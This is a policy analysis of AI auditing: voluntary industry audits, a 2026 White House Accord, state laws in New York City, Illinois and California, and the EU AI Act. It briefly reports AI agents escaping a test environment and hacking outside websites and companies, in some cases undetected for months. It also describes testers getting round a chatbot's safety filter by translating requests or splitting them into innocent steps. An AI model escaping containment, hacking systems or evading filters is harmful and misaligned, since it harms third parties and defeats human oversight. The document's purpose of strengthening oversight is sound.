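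A lab could rewrite the 500 requests in the Osterley test, translate them, or break them into innocent-looking steps, then see whether the count stays at one or jumps to 50. If it jumps, the original test's limit of two means very little. Neither a hired auditor nor a licensed verifier has much reason to pay for this, since the result would help its competitors just as much.

Findings like these can inform written standards. The engineering association IEEE drew directly on Gender Shades for its standard on facial analysis. Academics who sit on standards committees could also bring in views that are missing elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that many current evaluators share social circles and ideas about risk with AI company staff. A committee drawn from those circles might write an excellent standard for cyberattacks but overlook how a hiring tool treats disabled applicants.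 Some academics belong to the same circles, so the benefit depends on choosing people from outside them.

Researchers can also check auditors. One academic analysis of the accounting firm PwC's factory inspections found that inspectors had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. The inspections were confidential, which made them hard for others to check. Without a registry like the one Raji proposes, academics can review only the audits that companies choose to show them.

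### Limits and replies

The shortage of resources is serious. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Researchers who stay in universities often depend on companies for computing power, which affects the questions they ask. Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computers and funding from government and philanthropy. Many important audits would need far less. Gender Shades, for example, used 1,270 photographs and ordinary access to three products. The shortage matters most for tests of frontier models, where a thorough attempt to draw out a dangerous ability can take a great deal of computing and staff time.

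Company money and jobs can also make outsiders less independent than they look. Gebru worked for Microsoft when she helped publish unflattering results about its product, so a company connection doesn't always silence a researcher. But Google later dismissed AI researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Article 40's rule that researchers must disclose their funding is a sensible minimum. Disclosure helps readers judge where to be suspicious, though it can't reveal which studies a researcher decided not to start.

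Academic publishing is slow for products that change every few months. Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in April and May 2017 and published the following February. They had warned the companies beforehand, so by then IBM already had results from an updated version. Private notice followed by publication gives companies time to fix a problem without letting them hide it. A slow study can still be useful if the flaw persists. Facebook told the public it would stop discrimination in its job and housing advertisements, but repeated audits found that it continued.

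Outsiders usually see only the public version of a system, which is the hardest limit to overcome. When Osterley's chatbot refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. They also can't keep an old version to repeat a test after Osterley changes it. Longpre and colleagues observe that researchers like working on models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 2, partly because nobody can close their account. Controlled access of the kind Raji wants would solve much of this for products on sale. It would help less with a model that Osterley uses only internally, because outsiders may not know that it exists. Nonprofits that examine unreleased models, such as METR, do so by agreement with the companies.

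## The case for letting AI companies set standards and hire their auditors

Outsiders who want to test an unreleased model usually need its developer's permission. Much of the AI industry would like the whole system of checks to depend on developers' consent in this way. Each company would write its own safety rules, or agree on them with its competitors, and hire an outside auditor to check that it follows them.

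Supporters point to what company staff know and how quickly they can act. Osterley's engineers could start fixing a leaky filter the day they found it, without waiting for a legislature. A company can also hold back a product. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and no federal law required it to.

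Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, adds that unsafe products cost their makers money. In a post covered by AFP's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, he wrote that people won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions, so developers have "a strong natural incentive" to fix them, and that legal liability gives them another reason to do so. He gave the example of Muse, Meta's system of personal agents, which the company delayed for several months to make it safer and more secure. He also favours outside evaluators, and Meta already uses some.

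Zuckerberg's argument works best when the customer suffers from the failure. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and got into another organisation's website. As a bystander, that organisation couldn't punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription. It could sue, but lawsuits are slow. Children had been using Meta's social networks for many years before the company agreed, in August 2026, to a settlement worth billions of dollars over claims that it had deliberately made the networks addictive for children.

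### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Each company committed to four "layers of controls and audits". Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists.

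| Layer | What each company committed to | Date agreed on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
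| External auditor or evaluator | Have it assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" | Hire it by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the staff and auditors and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, and wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. He also said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026), but the four layers don't give any signer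 the right to inspect another.

The order of the dates is awkward because each company should hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check. It could sign a contract that fixes the scope and price before anyone knows what counts as a pass.

The accord sets no test of competence or independence for auditors, so a signer could choose an accounting firm, a nonprofit laboratory or a small consultancy. It also doesn't settle what the auditor must examine, because the company decides how its controls are intended to operate. As with the FRONTIER Act's annual audits, Osterley could pass by following its own narrow rules, for example with a filter meant to catch only English requests.

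The accord also doesn't require Osterley to publish the auditor's report. If the auditor finds the nine useful answers on a Monday and Osterley plans to release the model that Friday, the auditor reports to the board committee, which should make sure that staff fix the problem, but the accord doesn't say that the release has to wait.

Two signers had described their plans for outside assessors by October. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay to bring in staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and that OpenAI was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors it had not yet named. Anthropic may count Accenture as its auditor under the accord, since the text would not rule that out. The Jerusalem Post's account of the December meeting does not name an auditor for any of the six.

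Some of the companies were already doing much of this, so the accord may have changed the administration's position more than theirs. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, 2026). After the signing, Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

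### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, reports that its members use outside assessors for three purposes, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In a confirmation exercise, the assessor checks the company's own work. It might rerun Osterley's 500 requests, ask whether they measure help with a weapon or only general knowledge of biology, or examine the reasoning that led from the test result to the decision to release. Rerunning tests is often worthwhile. The forum reports that it can reveal errors in the original procedure or show that small changes in wording change a model's answers. Reviewing documents is a weaker check because the documents describe how Osterley designed its safeguards, and the safeguards may work differently in practice.

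For robustness, the assessor uses its own methods, such as writing new requests, translating the old ones, or attacking the filter as a terrorist might. For supplementation, Osterley brings in expertise it lacks, such as biologists who can design a realistic test. This can improve Osterley's work but doesn't check it, and a firm that designed a test would be a poor choice to audit that test later.

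The accord requires something close to confirmation, since the auditor must assess whether the company's existing controls work as intended. Probably only a robustness exercise would reveal the filter's weakness in other languages, and Osterley could skip that exercise without breaking its commitment.

The forum says outside assessments complement internal safety work but can't replace it. In its account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, based on what they think will produce useful results, and share the minimum information necessary. Developers have good reasons to be careful, because a leak could expose a model's weights or a method for getting past its safeguards. But when a company decides how deeply an auditor may look, it partly determines what the auditor can find. Bogen judges independence by how much the developer controls, and many of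 these arrangements would do badly on that test.

### The argument against compulsory audits

In 2024, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a software industry group, published the fullest argument against compulsory AI audits. *Enhancing AI Accountability*, by BSA policy director Shaundra Watson, accepts that compulsory audits work in finance. Watson credits this to detailed accounting standards and to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which disciplines bad auditors. AI had neither, and it had so few qualified auditors that companies might wait a long time for one.

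Watson also worries that a company might have to give an auditor its customers' personal data for a system to be tested properly, which would create another place the data could be stolen from. Small companies might be unable to pay for an audit, but their own staff could write an impact assessment, which documents the harm a system might do and how the company will limit it. Regulators could ask for these assessments when they investigate. Watson concludes that governments should not mandate outside audits until there are international standards to audit against.

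Some of this is out of date. ISO/IEC 42006, still a draft when Watson wrote, came out in 2025. But Kalkar and colleagues still found no accreditation for AI evaluators in late 2026, and testing remains difficult. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluations, called it "a mess" and said that assessing systems that act on their own involves many more sources of variation than assessing a model alone.

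The shortage of standards is a problem for voluntary audits too, because auditors need agreed criteria whether or not the client volunteered. The history of accounting also complicates BSA's comparison. American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have independent audits since the 1930s. Congress did not create the PCAOB to supervise their auditors until 2002, after Enron collapsed. But Enron had passed its audits, which supports Watson's warning about unsupervised auditors. A reasonable compromise would be to require audits only on questions of fact at first and to add more as standards appear.

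Industry can sometimes produce standards quickly. The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the insurer AIUC recently began offering a joint service that combines an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The service may suit a bank that wants to know whether a supplier's agent is reliable, but it would be of little help in judging whether Osterley's chatbot could help make a weapon.

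### A standards body run by the industry

OpenAI said on September 15, 2026, that it was working with other large developers on a joint standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they are looking to FINRA, the private regulator that oversees American brokers and investment firms, as a model. FINRA has powers that an AI version would lack without new legislation. The law requires most brokers to join it, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and it can fine or expel its members. A developer that disliked a ruling from a purely voluntary body could resign and keep selling its chatbot.

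The body might also start without Meta, one of the biggest developers. Zuckerberg thinks companies have enough reason to act individually (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, 2026).

The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the chief executives of both companies are calling for regulation and independent tests before release. In the meantime, they want to set their own audit criteria and choose their evaluators. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, told the AP that the companies aren't asking for more oversight from CAISI, which is equipped to provide it. Stosz now works at Transluce, an evaluator that has worked with both companies. The companies might answer that the government gave them reason to be wary in June, when it handled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 under unpublished criteria.

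OpenAI and Anthropic both want more than voluntary audits. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's compulsory reviews, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports, and Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. CNBC reports that both companies backed California's two new laws on AI verifiers and auditors. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators' funding should in the long run come from "pooled or government sources". Both companies therefore seem to treat the standards they write themselves as temporary. BSA, by contrast, wants governments to wait until standards exist, and Zuckerberg relies on the market and the courts.

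### Penalties, lenient auditors and small firms

The accord's critics object first that a company can break its promise without penalty. The safety commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023 are a precedent. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review by MIT Technology Review that found some progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity and watermarking, but said more work was needed on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems. It isn't clear how much of the progress came from the pledge. The companies moved more slowly where the promise would have exposed them to outside scrutiny, and the 2026 accord doesn't ask them to publish audit results. Before Trump returned to office, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said yes.

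Supporters can reply that the new promises are easier to check, since by January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. The board committee matters as well, because directors who have received a bad report can't later tell shareholders that they didn't know. That might help when executives ignore staff who have the expertise to see a danger. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor with a direct line to independent directors would give such a warning a second route, if the directors were willing to act on it.

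The freedom to choose a lenient auditor is harder to defend. Desai (2026), in the Fortune opinion article *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might assess controls it helped to design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the biggest risks, and customers could mistake its narrow report for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of their work.

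Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter entry rules would probably bring it business. But the gap is plain from the accord's wording. A stronger reason for caution is that rules written by established audit firms might exclude nonprofits such as METR, which know more about frontier models than most accountants do. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are qualified to assess everything. Defenders of company-chosen auditors can point to METR's report on how OpenAI's models escaped, for which METR took no payment from OpenAI. But METR could refuse payment because donors support it, and a commercial auditor could not do the same for long.

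The last objection is that large companies will write rules that suit them. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading developers are "creating a wall or a moat" with safety as the reason. The accord's signers are all very large, and they update the standards in meetings among themselves. Nolan reported that small developers have already complained about the government's unpublished framework.

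BSA cites the same small companies in arguing against compulsory audits. Which side is right depends on whom the rules cover. The FRONTIER Act's spending and revenue thresholds would exempt a start-up from outside audits. An industry standard has no such threshold unless its drafters add one. If banks and hospitals came to expect every supplier to have the kind of audit that OpenAI and Google can afford, a start-up would have to pay for one or lose the sale.

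## What laws already in force say about who may audit

Several governments have now passed laws on who may audit AI systems. Unlike voluntary promises such as the White House Accord, these laws bind companies. Most are so new that nobody has yet carried out an audit under them. The exception is a New York City law on hiring software, whose record is discouraging.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

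New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies in the city from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

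New York City's rules on automated employment decision tools allow almost anyone to be the auditor. The rules disqualify people who helped use, develop or distribute the tool, who work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who have a significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't register auditors or check their competence, and the employer or vendor chooses and hires the auditor.

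The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a tool passes 30 of every 100 white applicants to the interview stage and 18 of every 100 Black applicants. The auditor divides the second rate by the first and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.6, then does the same for men and women and for combinations of sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age. No ratio counts as a fail, so the employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination claim under another law. Without a pass mark, the exercise is closer to an evaluation than to an audit in the usual sense.

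Few employers appear to have done even this much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human's conclusion. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. So an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

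The city has been little better at detecting non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Of 32 companies they both examined, the department had found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, three-quarters didn't reach the right office. Most applicants had no way of knowing that a tool had ranked them, so they couldn't have complained.

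*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, reports that auditors struggled to get data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law defines in some detail what makes an auditor independent of the company, but it gives auditors no right to the company's records.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes a significant step beyond the California and New York laws by requiring developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement applies to only a handful of very large companies, which should make it much easier to see who has complied.

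According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the audits apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around its controls. An Illinois auditor would therefore have grounds to ask Osterley about a model that it uses only internally.

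Osterley would choose and hire its own auditor, but it would have to share the findings. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says that the public gets a redacted summary and that the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general, who alone can bring civil enforcement cases. Under Local Law 144, employers post reports on their websites, which officials may or may not check.

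*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that the trade group TechNet objected that the state would be "requiring private actors to make highly subjective determinations". The opposite objection, that the law requires too little judgment, seems at least as strong. Like the FRONTIER Act's annual auditor, an Illinois auditor could confirm that Osterley had followed its own framework without judging whether the framework was strict enough. Auditors who worry about being sued or criticised will probably prefer this narrow reading of the law.

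The audits and the duty to publish a framework both begin on January 1, 2028, so the first audit reports may not appear until late that year. A ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk starts a year earlier. Illinois could therefore sue Osterley during 2027 for lying about its safety measures, but Osterley would not need an auditor, who might detect such lies, until 2028.

Other states with similar laws require less auditing. New York requires only one independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply, according to WTOP News. California's SB 53, which makes large frontier developers publish and follow a safety framework, requires none. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection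 Committee. Illinois lawmakers still expect the three laws to work as a national standard, because they estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The Illinois rule would then set the standard for audits, unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and replaces it.

### California's verifiers and registered auditors

California has since passed two laws that set rules for auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026.

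SB 813 creates a state designation for IVOs. The Government Operations Agency must decide what applicants have to show, including technical expertise, a sound method for assessing risk, and independence from the companies they assess. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, taking account of conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

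Each independent verification organization will report once a year to the agency and the California Legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding. It doesn't have to report its findings, so state officials might not learn that a chatbot had failed its test.

#### How an audit affects a lawsuit

SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI. The main incentive in the early drafts was legal protection, which lawmakers weakened as the bill went through the Legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces successive versions of the text, which show the change.

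Suppose a terrorist uses advice from Osterley's chatbot in an attack, and a victim sues. Under an early draft of the law, Osterley could have offered its certificate as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the rest of the victim's case is sound. A later draft offered a rebuttable presumption, so the court would have assumed that Osterley took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Osterley can show the jury its audit, and the victim's lawyer can challenge it, for example by pointing out that the auditor tested the chatbot only in English.

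This is better for victims, who will not lose a case because a lenient verifier approved the chatbot. But Fathom's plan for voluntary verification relied on legal protection to persuade developers to join, and very little of that protection is left. A developer might still want an IVO's report for its customers or its insurer. Under the law, failing to follow a state standard does not by itself make a company liable, so ignoring the scheme carries little legal risk.

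#### What registered auditors must do

AB 1405 applies to "covered AI audits", which are checks of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An outside check on whether Osterley had followed its SB 53 framework would presumably count, but an attempt to trick the chatbot into misbehaving, unconnected with any state law, would not. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency.

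According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by giving its contact details, any certifications it holds, the California laws it audits against, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure has to name the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law requires auditors to assign competent people to each job, but it does not tell the agency to check an auditor's competence before registering it. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem.

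The independence rules are more demanding than New York City's in some ways. An auditor may not judge a system or process that it helped to design or run. It may not assign people who worked on the subject of the audit for the client within the past 12 months. People on the audit team may not look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law has no such rule. An auditor could sign Osterley's report and start work there days later. Brundage and colleagues wanted a cooling-off period to prevent this.

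The rules on reports are the most useful part of the law. Each report must set out the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, suggested remedies where appropriate, and whether the company followed its own safety rules. It must also describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the auditor's access or information. If Osterley refused to let the auditor test the chatbot with its safety filter off, the report would have to mention any resulting gap. But the report goes to Osterley, which doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, so an investigator might find the evidence later.

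The law treats licensed accountants as meeting most of its new rules if they follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting. This spares accounting firms from following two sets of rules. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against these accountants, so a board with long experience of financial audits may have to decide whether an accountant tested a language model properly.

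#### The governor's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom ordered the state to carry out parts of them early. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) refers to AI agents that had hacked companies, "in some instances undetected for months". It directs the Government Operations Agency to publish the IVO criteria by May 1, 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to set up the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, 13 months early. The order does not mention the ban on unregistered auditors, which still starts in 2029, so California will probably have a registry for about a year before auditors have to join it.

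The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, including whether large developers should have to let IVOs work inside their laboratories. The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 16, after consulting four outside experts. One was Gillian Hadfield, who devised regulatory markets with Jack Clark, and the report clearly shows her influence. Under the plan, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release.

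UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which draws on an Anadolu Agency report, adds that licensed IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures and give regulators their findings unredacted. SB 813 requires neither. Officials could also order a model shut down immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask for an injunction.

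The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose who examines them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A surcharge on what companies pay their auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The report leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children. Its co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to check for these other harms later. The licensing procedures may carry over, but the auditors' expertise is less likely to.

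None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

Other states have moved more cautiously. Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs, Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study, and Ohio has a bill on the subject. Connecticut's pilot could show whether verifiers can do useful work, but five firms are too few to settle whether competition makes them better or more lenient.

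### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any American law in requiring checks before sale, but it lets most companies do the checking themselves. Anyone who wants to sell a "high-risk" AI system must first complete a conformity assessment to confirm that the system meets the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The system's purpose determines who carries out the assessment.

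Under the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses it lists, including hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, and some uses in policing, migration and the courts. A company that sells hiring software checks its own documents and quality controls against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on its product. National authorities can demand the documents afterwards, but no outsider has to see them before the sale.

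The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance or guess their emotions. The provider may assess one of these itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. If no such standards exist, or the provider has followed them only in part, it must go to a notified body. When the users will be police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead. Government then assesses systems that government will use, which is sensible only if the supervisory authority is willing to reject a system the police want.

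Under the EU AI Act, AI built into products such as medical devices or lifts is high-risk if existing product law already requires an outside assessment. The Act adds its own requirements to that assessment, so a notified body that examines a scanner must also examine the AI that reads the scans.

National authorities designate and monitor notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and it can't sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. Its certificates last up to five years for products and four for other systems, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Those periods may suit a scanner better than a system that its developer updates every two months.

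According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers relied on self-assessment and limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but AI carries different risks. The Commission can later extend the use of notified bodies to the other listed uses without a new act of Parliament.

The same hiring tool would face quite different checks in New York and Paris. In New York an outsider would have to calculate a few ratios, and nobody would examine the rest of the system. In Paris the vendor could do the check itself, but it would have to examine the whole system, including whether a human can overrule it. If the vendor looks honestly or a regulator asks to see the file, an older applicant would probably do better under the European rules, because they require the vendor to look for bias in its data generally.

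The European assessments have not started. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, largely because the standards weren't ready.

#### External evaluators for general-purpose models

Osterley's chatbot would come under a separate part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models and has applied since August 2, 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. These developers must test their models and reduce the risks, but the Act itself doesn't require an outsider to do the testing.

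The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Osterley could skip the outside evaluators only if it showed that its new model was at least as safe as one that had already been through the process, or if it had searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. After release, it would have to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

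Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories choose their own evaluators, who don't need a license.

The Commission can also test a model itself if the developer's documents don't show whether it has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to help and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. Developers who refuse risk a fine. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026. American officials had no such legal right to access a model when they shut down Fable 5. However, the Act doesn't make developers wait for an evaluation before they release a model.

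### The main laws compared

| Law | Who may do the check | Who chooses or approves them | Compulsory? | What it covers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Anyone independent of the tool, the employer and the vendor | Employer or vendor chooses | Yes, within a year before use | Hiring tools' selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Enforced since July 5, 2023 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party | Developer chooses | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Compliance with safety duties | January 1, 2028 |
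| California SB 813 | Designated IVOs | State agency designates | No | Risks of any AI system or model | Criteria due May 1, 2027, under the governor's order |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors | State agency registers | No, but auditors must register | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registry due December 1, 2027; unregistered auditors barred from January 1, 2029 |
| EU AI Act, most listed uses, including hiring | The provider itself | Nobody | Yes, before sale | All the Act's high-risk requirements | December 2, 2027 |
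| EU AI Act, biometric systems | The provider if it fully applies official standards, otherwise a notified body | National authority designates notified bodies | Yes, before sale | All the Act's high-risk requirements | December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Usually a notified body | National authority designates notified bodies | Yes, before sale | Product safety rules and the Act's requirements | August 2, 2028 |
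| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Qualified external evaluators | Developer chooses | Only for signatories, with exceptions | Systemic risks | Duties under the Act since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

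## Why legislatures and agencies are slow to set AI safety standards

Most of the laws on AI auditors won't take full effect until 2027 or later, and the European Union has already postponed its high-risk rules once. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this gap between technology and law the "pacing problem". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with two colleagues, Marchant attributes the problem to two causes. Legislators write laws for existing technology and rarely include a way to keep those laws current, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower.

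Acting earlier has its own problem, which the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

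Colorado acted early, passing a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but legislators replaced it before its main duties began. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version, signed on May 14, 2026, relies on notices, and that the privacy group EPIC thinks it removes many important safety and testing requirements. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, so legislators may have replaced it partly because of the litigation, not only because they had second thoughts.

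Waiting to regulate, however, can make rules more disruptive. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer says that more than a billion people regularly use its products (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A rule that forced the company to withdraw a model would disrupt far more people now than it would have in 2022.

Legislators who act quickly after an accident can also write a bill that doesn't cover it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require some developers to report incidents and keep the ability to shut down their systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only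 systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered it.

### Eleven bills in Congress

The broadest AI safety proposal in Congress in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The House sends a bill to every committee whose subject it touches, and any of them can hold it up. Because the draft also covered classrooms, cybersecurity and research funding, it would have gone to as many as eight committees.

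The sponsors instead split most of it into 11 bills, which the House Science Committee approved by the end of the summer. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The full House had still not voted on any of the 11 by September 17, when Obernolte told an industry conference that the process was "frustratingly slow", as Saxena reports.

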